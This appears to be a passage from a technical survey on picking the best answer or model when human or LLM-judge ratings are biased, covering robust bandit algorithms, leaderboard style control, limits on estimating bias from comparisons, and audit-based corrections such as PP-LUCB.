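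Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, look for the arm with the highest mean by discarding a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings and averaging the rest. This protects against extreme scores but doesn't help with yes-or-no votes, because a corrupted yes looks like any other yes. Discarding 10% of the votes at each end raises A's approval from 70% to 75% and B's apparent approval from 72% to 77.5%, so B still leads.

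### The effective gap

Altschuler and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by the *effective gap*, which is what remains of a gap in the least favourable case:

effective gap = (θ_best − U_best) − (θᵢ + Uᵢ) = Δ − (U_best + Uᵢ).

If every effective gap is positive, a version of successive elimination finds the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of ratings it needs grows like the sum of 1/(effective gap)². This is the same formula as without corruption, except that effective gaps replace ordinary ones.

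They also proved a lower bound of the same form. They start with a hard problem that has no corruption and show that its ratings could also have come from a corrupted problem whose true medians are further apart. Any rule that solves the corrupted problem must therefore also solve the original, so it needs at least as many ratings as the original requires. If an effective gap is zero or negative, corruption can make the two arms look the same, and no rule can then guarantee a better than even chance of picking the right one.

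Not every elimination rule can be adapted in this way. Median elimination and exponential-gap elimination are allowed to drop the best arm in an early round as long as a nearly equal one survives. If corruption changes between rounds, each replacement can be worse than it looks, and these losses can add up. Successive elimination avoids the problem because it keeps the best arm in every round.

### The five answers with a bias of at most 0.03

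A limit of U = 0.03 covers the biased version of the example, in which raters over-approve B by 0.06, if we read each range below as a range for true quality plus an unknown shift that is the same for all five answers. Only differences in bias affect the order, so over-approving B by 0.06 is equivalent to over-approving it by 0.03 and under-approving the other four by 0.03.

| Answer | Apparent quality | Range after unlimited ratings | Gap | Effective gap | Increase in 1/gap² |
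|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.67–0.73 | – | – | – |
| B | 0.72 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.04 | −0.02 | no number of ratings is enough |
| C | 0.60 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 6.3 times |
| D | 0.50 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 2.0 times |
| E | 0.40 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.6 times |

The ranges for A and B overlap, so either could be the best. C can't be the best, because the top of its range is below the bottom of B's.

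The rule proposed by Altschuler and colleagues would still wrongly return B in this example. Like ordinary successive elimination, it drops an answer whose average is more than 2r(n) below the leader's, where r(n) is the confidence radius. This is safe when all the effective gaps are positive, because the best answer then also has the highest apparent quality, but here B's effective gap is negative.

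A safer rule drops an answer only when its average is more than 2r(n) + 2U below the leader's. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within r(n) of the answer's apparent quality. When this holds, the best answer's average trails any rival's by less than 2r(n) + 2U, so the rule never drops the best answer.

In a typical run of the biased example, the safer rule drops E after about 550 ratings per answer, D after 1,620 and C after 13,900. It never drops A, which is only 0.02 behind B, because the margin can't fall below 0.06, so it needs a separate stopping condition. If it stops when the noise margin, 2r(n), falls to 0.06, it uses about 44,000 ratings and can return the set {A, B}. Ordinary successive elimination would use about 302,000 ratings and wrongly return B alone.

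Allowing for bias raises the number of ratings needed to drop C from 4,570 to 33,500 per answer, even if the raters are in fact unbiased. If they under-approved A and B by 0.03 and over-approved C by 0.03, C would appear only 0.04 behind A and would have to stay in the set. Only an answer with a true gap of more than 4U, here 0.12, is sure to be dropped eventually, whatever the biases are.

A buyer who can use only one answer must still choose between A and B. If the limit holds, A's true quality can exceed B's by at most 0.73 − 0.69 = 0.04, so choosing B loses no more than that. Choosing A could lose 0.08. A cautious buyer would therefore choose B and, in this example, lose the full 0.04.

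### Corruption with a fixed total

Zhong and colleagues limit the total amount of corruption instead of its share. At each step, an adversary can alter the rating each arm would receive, and the total corruption, C, is the sum of the largest alteration at each step. Their algorithm, probabilistic sequential shrinking, resembles sequential halving but picks one of the surviving arms at random for each rating. After T ratings of K arms, the arm it returns is within 8C⌈log₂K⌉/T of the best, except with a probability that falls exponentially in T.

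For five answers, the limit on the loss is 24C/T. If a prankster reverses 100 votes, C is 100, and the limit is 0.16 after 15,000 ratings and 0.016 after 150,000. It shrinks because honest ratings accumulate while C stays at 100. A shared bias, however, affects new ratings as much as old ones. If raters over-approve B by 0.06, C is about 0.06T, and the limit stays at 1.44 however long the test runs. This guarantees nothing, since approval rates can't differ by more than 1.

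Selecting answers at random helps against an adversary who would otherwise know which answer comes next and time its corruption accordingly. Zhong and colleagues found that random selection lowers the limit on the loss by a factor of K compared with a fixed schedule. It doesn't reduce the effect of a preference for B, which affects B's ratings whenever they are collected.

### Cheap ratings with a known limit on bias

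In *multi-fidelity* best-arm identification, the buyer can measure each arm in several ways, some cheaper and less accurate than others. *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the buyer knows a limit ζ on the bias of each type of measurement, and that the most expensive type has no bias. Its version of LUCB calculates an interval for each arm from each type of measurement, adding ζ to the margin of error, and then uses the arm's highest lower bound and lowest upper bound.

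Suppose an ordinary rating costs 1 and an audit, which is right on average, costs 20. A shift common to all the ordinary ratings no longer cancels when we compare them with audits, so ζ must be at least 0.06 to cover the whole of B's bias. For an inferior answer, the gap left by ordinary ratings is the best answer's true quality minus the sum of the inferior answer's apparent quality and ζ. For the best answer, the gap is its apparent quality minus the sum of ζ and the second-best answer's true quality. A type of measurement is useful for an answer only if the gap it leaves is positive, and the total cost of using it is then proportional to the price of one measurement divided by the squared gap.

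| Answer | Gap left by ordinary ratings | Relative cost with ordinary ratings | Gap left by audits | Relative cost with audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | no use | 0.04 | 12,500 |
| B | −0.08 | no use | 0.04 | 12,500 |
| C | 0.04 | 625 | 0.10 | 2,000 |
| D | 0.14 | 51 | 0.20 | 500 |
| E | 0.24 | 17 | 0.30 | 222 |

The cheapest plan uses ordinary ratings to rule out C, D and E, and audits to compare A and B. Its relative cost is about 25,700, only 7% less than auditing every answer, because nearly all the cost comes from auditing A and B, which ordinary ratings can't tell apart. Ordinary ratings would save much more if the pool contained hundreds of mediocre answers.

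*Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (Poiani, Degenne and colleagues, 2024) gives a tighter lower bound on the total cost and an algorithm that achieves it as δ goes to zero. It also shows that the type of measurement with the best ratio of gap to cost isn't always the right one. With two arms, the best plan almost always uses a single type of measurement for each arm.

These guarantees all depend on knowing ζ. *Adaptive multi-fidelity optimization with fast learning rates* (2026) points out that the bias is usually unknown in practice and that earlier work had to guess it. The paper counts as bias only the error left after the best order-preserving adjustment of the scale, so a cheap measurement that compresses all the scores but keeps their order does little harm. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) considers cheap measurements whose bias bound shrinks as they are used. This assumption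 could suit an automatic judge that improves during a test, but not a lasting preference among raters.

### Old ratings that may be biased

A team may already have thousands of ratings from last year or from another country. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, proved that without a limit on the bias, no rule can both use such data when it helps and ignore it when it misleads.

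The proof compares two problems in which the old data favour the same arm. In the first, the old data are accurate. In the second, new data would favour the other arm by the same margin. Any rule that relies on the old data enough to need substantially fewer new ratings in the first problem will need more new ratings than an ordinary rule in the second. Even unlimited old data wouldn't help, because knowing the old averages exactly doesn't show how far the new ones differ.

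With a limit V on the difference between an arm's old and new averages, their algorithm, LUCB-H, can use the old data safely. For each arm it calculates one interval from the new ratings alone and another from all the ratings together. With N new ratings and S old ones, the radius of the combined interval after t rounds is

√(2·ln(Kt/δ)/(N + S)) + V·S/(N + S).

The first term accounts for noise and the second for bias. LUCB-H uses the higher of the two lower bounds and the lower of the two upper bounds. If there are many more old ratings than new ones, the combined radius can't fall much below V, so the old ratings narrow the arm's quality to a range, as in the example with A to E.

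Yang and colleagues' bound on the number of new ratings falls by an amount proportional to S·(1 − 4η/Δ) for each inferior arm, or by nothing if this is negative. Here η is V plus the old average minus the new one. Suppose V is 0.03 and the old ratings are unbiased, so that η is also 0.03. The reduction is then proportional to 60% of the old ratings of E and 40% of those of D, and the old ratings of B and C don't reduce the bound at all. The old data are again most useful for the answers that needed few ratings anyway.

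LUCB-H assumes that the new ratings are correct on average. It can help a team whose old raters were unsuitable but whose new raters are suitable. If both groups overrate the same confident prose, however, the old and new averages will agree and both will be wrong.

### The same problem in simulation

Engineers often compare designs by simulation, using inputs estimated from real data. A bank might test staffing plans with a customer arrival rate estimated from a few weeks of records. If that rate is wrong, more simulation runs only give a more precise result for the wrong rate. The ranking-and-selection guarantees reviewed by Hong and colleagues apply to the mean of the sampled output, so they can hold for the simulation even if the chosen plan is wrong for the bank.

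Song and Kim (2025), in *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection*, divide the budget between running simulations and collecting better input data. They choose the design with the highest probability of being the best, given the input data. As the budget grows, this probability approaches 1 exponentially fast if every source of input data gets a share. For human ratings, the equivalent of better input data would be evidence about the raters' bias, which more of the same ratings can't provide.

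Song and Kim note that when better input data aren't available, some researchers choose the design that does best in the worst case over a set of plausible inputs. If the limit is 0.03 for every answer, this rule picks the answer with the highest apparent quality, because it subtracts 0.03 from all of them. Limits that differ between answers can change the choice. If B is clearly the more flattering answer, a buyer might allow for a bias of up to 0.08 on B but only 0.02 on A. In the worst case, B's true quality is then 0.64 and A's is 0.68, so the rule picks A.

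### Where could a limit for human raters come from?

Some bounds on bias come from knowing who the raters are. If a platform has good evidence that at most 2% of its votes come from bots, the bots can move an approval rate by at most 0.02. This bound does not cover bias from preferences that real people share.

Published measurements of bias give a rough idea of how much to allow for. In Prolific's HUMAINE data, a lead of one standard deviation in flattery added 0.113 to an answer's measured strength. Allowing for a lead of two standard deviations would set the limit on bias at about 0.23 in the difference in strength, or about 0.05 in approval rate for answers near 0.70. An answer would then have to win more than 55.6% of its duels to rule out flattery as the explanation. Under the win rates assumed earlier, A wins often enough against C (60.9%) but not against B (54.6%).

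The limit could be much larger if the buyer cares about factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that raters missed 17 percentage points more factual errors when the tone was assertive than when it was cautious. In the biased example, a limit of 0.17 on the difference in bias would leave A, B and C in the set. If the answers could contain defects that raters cannot notice, such as the security flaw with a bias of 0.62, the buyer could not exclude any answer.

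These figures are averages, but a limit has to cover every answer in the test. If biases are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, a limit of 0.077 covers all five answers with 95% probability. Covering 100 answers with the same probability requires a limit of 0.104. If the limit has a 5% chance of being too low and the rating test has a 5% chance of error, the combined risk can be as high as 10%.

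Setting the limit too low is usually worse than setting it too high. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, LUCB-H with too high a limit performed about as well as a rule that ignored the old data. Setting the limit somewhat too low for the inferior arms alone did little harm, but when it was also too low for the best arm, the old data could mislead LUCB-H, which then did worse than ordinary LUCB. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from past records or expert knowledge. For human raters, past records help only if they include some judgements without the shared bias.

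Some statistical methods don't need a known limit. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) constructs a valid interval when the share of corrupted observations is unknown. According to *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025), not knowing this share is a significant disadvantage. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026), which assumes that honest observations are normally distributed, explains that the interval has to allow for corruption even when the data contain none. Corruption can show up in normal data by distorting the shape of the distribution, but it can't show up this way in yes-or-no votes, because an approval rate of 72% looks the same whether or not the votes are honest.

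A team without a credible limit on the bias can still report how much bias would change the result. In the biased example, B's apparent lead is 0.02 over A, 0.12 over C, 0.22 over D and 0.32 over E. With finite ratings, the team should subtract the noise margin from each lead. Someone who thinks B's flattering tone could raise its score by 0.05 can then see that A might be better than B but C could not.

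## Can the bias be measured and removed using the ratings alone?

Comparisons alone can't separate quality from style in a fixed set of answers such as A to E, so a team that has no limit on the bias can't estimate it from the ratings alone. Public leaderboards use a correction called *style control*, which can work for ranking models that each answer many prompts. If raters seem to favour long answers, the correction involves adding length to the Bradley-Terry model, estimating how much it helps an answer win, and subtracting that from each answer's strength.

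### How a leaderboard controls for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, introduced style control in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set the log-odds that the left-hand model wins to

(s_left − s_right) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists), and each γ is the effect of that feature on the vote. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length, so a 20-token difference gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the γs together, and the leaderboard ranks the models by strength alone. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude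 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Arena's current method has more terms, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the model on the left, and also models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation, so in May Arena added a term for each bias. Its search leaderboard has used the plain Bradley-Terry model by default since August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

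A leaderboard can estimate these effects because a model's style varies between prompts, while the regression treats its strength as constant. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes the difference to length. But the longer answers may also be better. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can both lengthen and improve an answer to a reasoning question. In that case, the regression would remove real quality along with the bias. Prolific's estimate for flattery, which also adjusts for model strength, has the same weakness.

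Arena also gives less weight to pairs of models that appear often. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says this keeps the scores "unbiased" no matter how the site chooses pairs. The weighting addresses bias from the choice of pairs, but not a preference the voters share.

### Why comparisons can't separate quality from a fixed feature

Each of the answers A to E has only one style, so there is no variation within an answer to learn from. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that comparisons then carry no information about the bias. Let xᵢ describe the style of answer i, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. In their model, the log-odds that a judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b are

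θₐ − θᵦ + c(xₐ − xᵦ) + κ.

Here θ is true quality on the Bradley-Terry scale, c is the bias towards the feature, and κ is a preference for whichever answer comes first. Now choose any number δ, add δxᵢ to every θᵢ and subtract δ from c. The log-odds become

(θₐ + δxₐ) − (θᵦ + δxᵦ) + (c − δ)(xₐ − xᵦ) + κ.

The δ terms cancel, leaving the original expression. Both sets of values predict the same result for every comparison, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. The comparisons determine κ and the apparent quality θᵢ + cxᵢ (up to a constant), but not how apparent quality divides into θ and c.

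Suppose B is the only flattering answer in the biased example. Measured as log-odds of approval, A's apparent strength is 0.847 and B's is 0.944, so B wins 52.4% of their duels. If c is 0.281, B's true strength is 0.663 and A is better, which is World 1 from the earlier proof. If c is zero, B is better, which is World 2.

Xu and colleagues note that specialists in psychological measurement have long known about this problem. They also checked it on 48 pools of answers, each judged by one of four language models. For each pool, they tried different values of c, refitted the qualities each time, and measured how well the model fitted the verdicts. Changing c by up to 1 in either direction did not change the fit in any pool, including the largest, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this result, so the experiment checks the calculation but adds no further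 evidence.

### What the correction assumes

Statistical software can still return a value for c. A Bayesian fit starts from a *prior*, an assumption about which values are plausible before any ratings arrive. Xu and colleagues use normal priors centred on zero for both the qualities and the bias. With unlimited comparisons, the estimate is

c = λ·Σ(φᵢ − φ̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / (λ·Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + 1/τ²),

where φᵢ is apparent quality, bars mark averages, λ sets how strongly the prior pulls the qualities towards zero, and τ is the standard deviation of the prior on c. The formula treats any relationship between apparent quality and the feature as bias, apart from some shrinkage. It therefore assumes that flattering answers are, on average, no better or worse than plain ones.

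With the paper's usual settings (λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1), the estimated bias for the five answers is 0.65, more than twice the true bias of 0.281. Most of the estimate comes from B being a better answer than D and E. Subtracting it lowers B from 0.944 to 0.29, which is below C, and the method correctly picks A. But if raters were unbiased and B really were the best answer, the ratings would be the same and the method would still pick A.

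The assumption is safer when a pool has many answers of each style and the styles are assigned at random. Xu and colleagues built such pools to test the correction. Each pool had 30 short descriptions of the Moon, made from six true or false statements, and five of the descriptions were fully correct. About half the descriptions had extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no facts, and the researchers kept these clauses nearly uncorrelated with accuracy. They measured the share of the five correct descriptions that each judge ranked in the top five.

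| Judge | Pools | Share found without correction | Share found with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Seven stronger judges | 1–3 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
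| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The correction helped most with judges that could recognise accuracy but favoured elaborate answers. When each judge is tested separately, only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant, because the other three judges with large gains had too few pools. A much simpler method, which removes the part of the uncorrected scores that length predicts, did equally well on the biased judges. In a simulation, correcting an unbiased judge reduced the share found from 0.86 to 0.79.

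The correction does harm when the feature correlates strongly enough with real quality. Xu and colleagues simulated judges while raising the correlation between quality and style. The benefit fell steadily and became a loss at a correlation of about 0.5 in the baseline setting. In other settings, that point ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, and it was lowest when the bias was small or the pool had only 15 items. With a small bias, there is less to gain from the correction, so a weaker correlation makes it harmful. Xu and colleagues warn against using any of these values as a threshold for real tasks.

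On real data, correcting the ratings has helped in some cases and hurt in others. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length reduced the share of top summaries found from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt, the share of top answers found fell from 0.58 to 0.52. But on a subset of LLMBar made up of pairs in which the worse answer looks more attractive, correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human verdicts from 58% to 86%. That correction was fitted to some of the human verdicts, so the gain doesn't show that comparisons alone are enough to remove the bias.

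### Does this apply to human raters?

The proof doesn't depend on who makes the comparisons, so it applies to people as well as language models. It also covers approval ratings. If an answer's average rating is θᵢ + cxᵢ, the same exchange between θ and c leaves every average unchanged.

The biases measured in model judges don't carry over to human raters. GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two equally accurate answers every time, but Prolific's human voters gave longer answers no advantage. The crossing points, where a correction starts to hurt, come from simulations with assumed biases and spreads of quality, so they don't show where that would happen with human raters either. A team that uses human raters would need its own evidence that the style it wants to correct for is unrelated to quality.

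### Changing the order or the style

Position bias is easy to estimate because an answer's position can be changed without changing the answer. Suppose A's true lead over B is 0.184 in log-odds and κ, the bias toward the first answer, is 0.2. A then wins 59.5% of duels when it comes first (log-odds 0.384) and 49.6% when it comes second (log-odds −0.016). The average of the two log-odds is A's lead, and half their difference is κ. Xu and colleagues measured κ this way for all 15 judges. It ranged from −2.40 to 1.74, and at −2.40 a judge picks the first of two equally good answers only 8% of the time.

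To estimate a style bias in the same way, the same content has to appear in two styles. Xu and colleagues call this a *paired rendering design*. Suppose an editor writes a plain version of B, called B′, with the flattery removed and everything else unchanged. In a duel between B and B′, true quality cancels and only c is left:

1. B beats B′ in 57.0% of duels, which gives c = 0.281.
2. B beats A in 52.4% of duels, an apparent lead of 0.097.
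3. Subtracting the bias gives 0.097 − 0.281 = −0.184, so A is better than B by 0.184.

Both win rates are noisy, so if the team splits its duels evenly between the two comparisons, it needs about 1,300 duels to reduce the chance of misordering A and B to 5%. Comparing A directly with B′ would take about 320. The indirect method is worthwhile when one estimate of c can correct many answers, or when rewriting all of them would take too much work.

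The 48 pools described above each contained 8 to 40 pairs of this kind, with a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. When Xu and colleagues treated the two versions as separate answers with unrelated qualities, the verdicts contained no information about c. When they gave both versions the same quality, changing c by 1 reduced the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by up to 10.8 in the smallest pools and 172.7 in the largest. A reduction of 10.8 makes the verdicts about 49,000 times less likely. The verdicts were the same in both analyses, so all the new information came from knowing which answers shared content.

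This method assumes that the rewrite changes only the style. If the editor also removes a helpful explanation, c will include the loss of quality. The method also assumes that the bias is about equally large for every answer the team corrects, but this may not hold, because raters may respond more to praise about their own lives than to praise about a computer program.

Paired styles can't reveal an error that no rater notices. If B is a program with a hidden security flaw, B and B′ both contain the flaw and both benefit from the raters' ignorance of it. Their duels measure the effect of the flattery but not of the flaw, which added 0.62 to B's approval rate in the earlier example. If someone wrote a third version without the flaw, raters who can't see the difference would choose it about half the time. Only somebody who already knew about the flaw could recognise that 50% as a failure by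 the raters. The same is true of a factual mistake that the raters also believe.

Random assignment without paired content prevents users' choice of model from skewing the results, but it doesn't remove a bias that the users share. Arena assigns models at random on its leaderboard for AI agents. Some of the leaderboard's measures still come from users' approval and praise, so a model that flatters users could score higher.

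### Checking a correction on a few trusted items

A team can also use outside judgements to decide whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues propose a *trusted-anchor gate*, in which the team gets trusted verdicts on a few pairs and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. Xu and colleagues tested the gate on 60 pools from five judges, drawing 100 different sets of trusted pairs for each pool.

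| Trusted pairs | Wrongly turned on, out of 6,000 decisions | Turned on when it would help | Share of top items found when it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 22% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 34% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0 | 49% | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0 | 59% | 0.76 |

In the pools where the correction helped, always applying it would have found 0.85 of the top items. The gate is therefore cautious and misses many useful corrections. The zeros are weaker evidence than 6,000 decisions suggest, because those decisions come from only 60 pools. With 95% confidence, the share of pools in which the gate ever makes this mistake could still be as high as 6%.

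Forty pairs are 9% of the pairs in a pool of 30, and having experts judge that many for every pool would be expensive. The team can reuse the decision for similar pools, but only while the relationship between style and quality stays the same. A gate also tests only the proposed correction. Even if the trusted verdicts favour correcting for length, B may still be ahead because of flattery.

### When known features make the bias estimable

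Comparisons can't identify c in Xu and colleagues' model because every answer has its own unrestricted quality, which can absorb any bias. If quality depends on a few known features, there is less freedom. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, studied such a case, in which evaluators mark one known group of options too high or too low. Their model for a rating is

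y = x·γ + zω + noise.

The vector x lists an option's features, and γ gives their true effects. The group label z is 1 or −1, and ω is the bias. Because ω is added for one group and subtracted for the other, evaluators favour one group by 2ω. We can identify the bias from the ratings if the options differ enough that no combination of features exactly reproduces the group label.

For example, suppose a fact-checker scores the accuracy of answers A to E as 3, 2.6, 2, 1 and 0, and true approval rises linearly with accuracy. The ratings of the plain answers, A, C, D and E, fit the line 0.40 + 0.10 × accuracy. This line predicts 0.66 for B, but raters give it 0.72, so the excess of 0.06 is the bias (2ω).

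The correction depends mostly on the straight line. Since B is the only flattering answer, its corrected quality is whatever the line predicts, and its own ratings are used only to estimate the bias. If B were better than its accuracy score suggests, perhaps because it was clearer, the method would count the effect of that clarity as bias.

Estimating the bias can also conflict with adaptive rating. Once a rule has dropped C, D and E, the ratings of A and B aren't enough to determine both the slope of the line and the bias. Gaucher and colleagues show that, for this reason, a rule may have to keep sampling clearly inferior options. Rules that sample only the likely winners can keep choosing the wrong option.

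Their algorithm runs ordinary elimination within each group, where a shared bias doesn't change the order. It estimates ω separately, sampling inferior options where necessary, until it can tell which group contains the best option. In the worst case, its regret after T ratings grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for the same problem without bias. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 464 and 100 for 10,000 ratings. Gaucher and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better. These regret results don't give the number of ratings needed to identify the best option, but the need to sample inferior options applies to both problems.

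A large bias is no harder to correct than a small one under this model, because the rule has to estimate both to the same precision. The difficulty depends on how closely the features predict the group. If nearly all the accurate answers are also flattering, the ratings give little information about whether raters are responding to accuracy or flattery.

### Removing one bias can increase another

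Correctly estimating one bias may not improve the result if raters have several. Suppose a team picks the best-looking of 100 candidates. The candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.05, and raters have two independent biases, towards length and towards confidence, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the team removes the length bias completely, the winner's expected lead in true quality over the average candidate rises from 0.096 to 0.108. But the winner's expected confidence bias also rises, from 0.034 to 0.039, because confidence now accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences between candidates.

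The correction is still worthwhile in that example, but it may not be when a team trains a model on the corrected scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers as intended. The model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. One plausible reason is that caveats take up tokens, so a model trained to be brief drops them.

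One paper proves that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces the bias with another or removes real quality. This holds even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known, because the trained model writes answers outside the set. None of the 30 published corrections the paper surveys came with enough evidence to rule out such side effects. It recommends testing a correction on the answers that training or best-of-N selection actually produces, starting from at least two different models, and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

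## Can a small number of trusted labels restore the guarantee?

A team can restore the guarantee with audits, provided the audits are right on average. In an audit, for example, an expert might check every claim in an answer that a crowd worker only skims. The team collects cheap ratings of many answers and audits some of them to estimate how far off the cheap ratings are. This works for a bias of any size, but close candidates still need hundreds of audits, and any bias the experts share stays in the result.

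In *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (2026), Ao, Chen and colleagues developed the method for cases where a language model provides the cheap judgments. They published the paper in January, extended it in March and revised the extension in November.

### Why averaging the audited cases can fail

In each round, the team picks an arm, draws a case (such as a prompt or a customer's message) and gets a *proxy score* F between 0 and 1 from the cheap judge. It then decides whether to buy an audit, Y, of the same case. An arm's true quality θ is the average of Y over all cases. The proxy's bias can differ between arms and between kinds of case, and the team doesn't need to know a limit on that bias, which multi-fidelity methods require. Ao and colleagues set the cost of a score at 1 and an audit at 20, based on one cent for a model call and 20 cents for 30 seconds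 of an expert's time.

Without audits, the team faces the two-world problem from earlier. Simply averaging audit results doesn't solve it, because teams usually audit cases that look suspicious or important, and these aren't typical. The following table simplifies an example from the proof by Ao and colleagues. In it, the team audits every answer with a high proxy score and a random 10% of those with a low one.

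| Proxy score | Share of each model's answers | Share audited | Experts approve, model M | Experts approve, model N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Low | 50% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| All answers (true quality) | | | 50% | 62.5% |
| Audited answers only | | | 70.5% | 31.8% |

N is the better model, but M looks far better among the audited answers. More audits under the same policy would only bring the two averages closer to 70.5% and 31.8%. Few judges would be as wrong about N as this one. But the averages are biased whenever the chance of an audit depends on something related to quality, and when the candidates are close, a small bias can reverse their order.

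### Correcting for the choice of cases

True quality is the average proxy score plus the average *residual*, Y − F, which is the expert's verdict minus the proxy score:

θ = E[F] + E[Y − F].

The first part is cheap to estimate, and the second requires audits. Let π be the probability that the team audits a given case, and let A be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each case then gets a corrected score,

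H = F + (A/π)(Y − F).

The average of H converges to θ for the following reasons:

1. Consider a case with proxy score F on which an expert would give the verdict Y. Since A is 1 with probability π, the expected value of A/π is 1.
2. The expected value of H for that case is therefore F + (Y − F) = Y, however inaccurate F is.
3. The average of Y over all cases is θ, so the proxy's bias has dropped out.

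This is called *inverse-propensity weighting*. In the table above, this means counting each audited low-scoring answer ten times, because the proxy scores cancel on average. Out of 100 answers from N, experts see the 50 high-scoring ones and approve 12.5 on average, and they see five low-scoring ones and approve all five. The estimate is (12.5 + 10 × 5)/100, or 62.5%, which is correct.

In the running example, suppose A to E are now models that each answer many prompts. A crowd worker rates every answer, and θ is the share of a model's answers that experts would approve. The crowd approves 72% of B's answers, and experts would approve 66%. In 1,000 of B's answers, the crowd wrongly approves 100 and wrongly rejects 40. If the team audits a random 100 of these answers, it should find about ten wrong approvals and four wrong rejections. With those counts, the average residual (expert label minus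 crowd label) is (4 − 10)/100 = −0.06, which corrects B's estimate from 0.72 to 0.66 and puts B behind A.

The correction requires a known, nonzero audit probability π for every case. If the team never audits answers in Spanish, it learns nothing about the proxy's bias on them. If a reviewer picks the cases that feel wrong, nobody knows π, and the weights can't be calculated. Ao and colleagues therefore advise recording π at the time of each decision and keeping a minimum audit rate in every segment.

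Other recent work also relies on random audits. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends them as the default whenever there is money for human labels, because the estimate is unbiased even if the model that predicts the labels is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with automatic judges that were too generous, judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases. The method's intervals remained valid each time, although worse judges can make it less efficient.

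### When to stop: confidence sequences and PP-LUCB

An unbiased estimate doesn't tell the team when it has enough data. For that, Ao and colleagues use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with high probability, all contain the true value. The team can therefore check the results after every case and stop whenever it likes. After n cases, the interval for an arm extends this far on either side of its corrected average:

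[ψ(n/4) + ψ(n/π_min²)]/n, where ψ(v) = 1.7·√(v·(ln ln(2v) + 0.72·ln(5.2/α))).

Here π_min is the lowest audit probability the team allows, and α is δ/(2K). The first term accounts for noise in the proxy scores, and the second accounts for noise in the residuals.

The algorithm, PP-LUCB ("prediction-powered" LUCB), runs LUCB, including its stopping test, with these intervals. In each round, it gets a proxy score for one new case from the leader and one from the challenger. It then sets and records an audit probability for each case, and audits the case with that probability.

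The chance of a wrong choice stays below δ as long as every audit probability is at least π_min. To save money, the probability should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared residual, which puts more audits where the proxy is less reliable. Suppose the crowd wrongly approves 7% of all A's answers and wrongly rejects another 7%. Experts then reject 10% of the answers the crowd approved and approve 23% of those it rejected. The rule would audit the rejected answers about 1.5 times as often as the approved ones.

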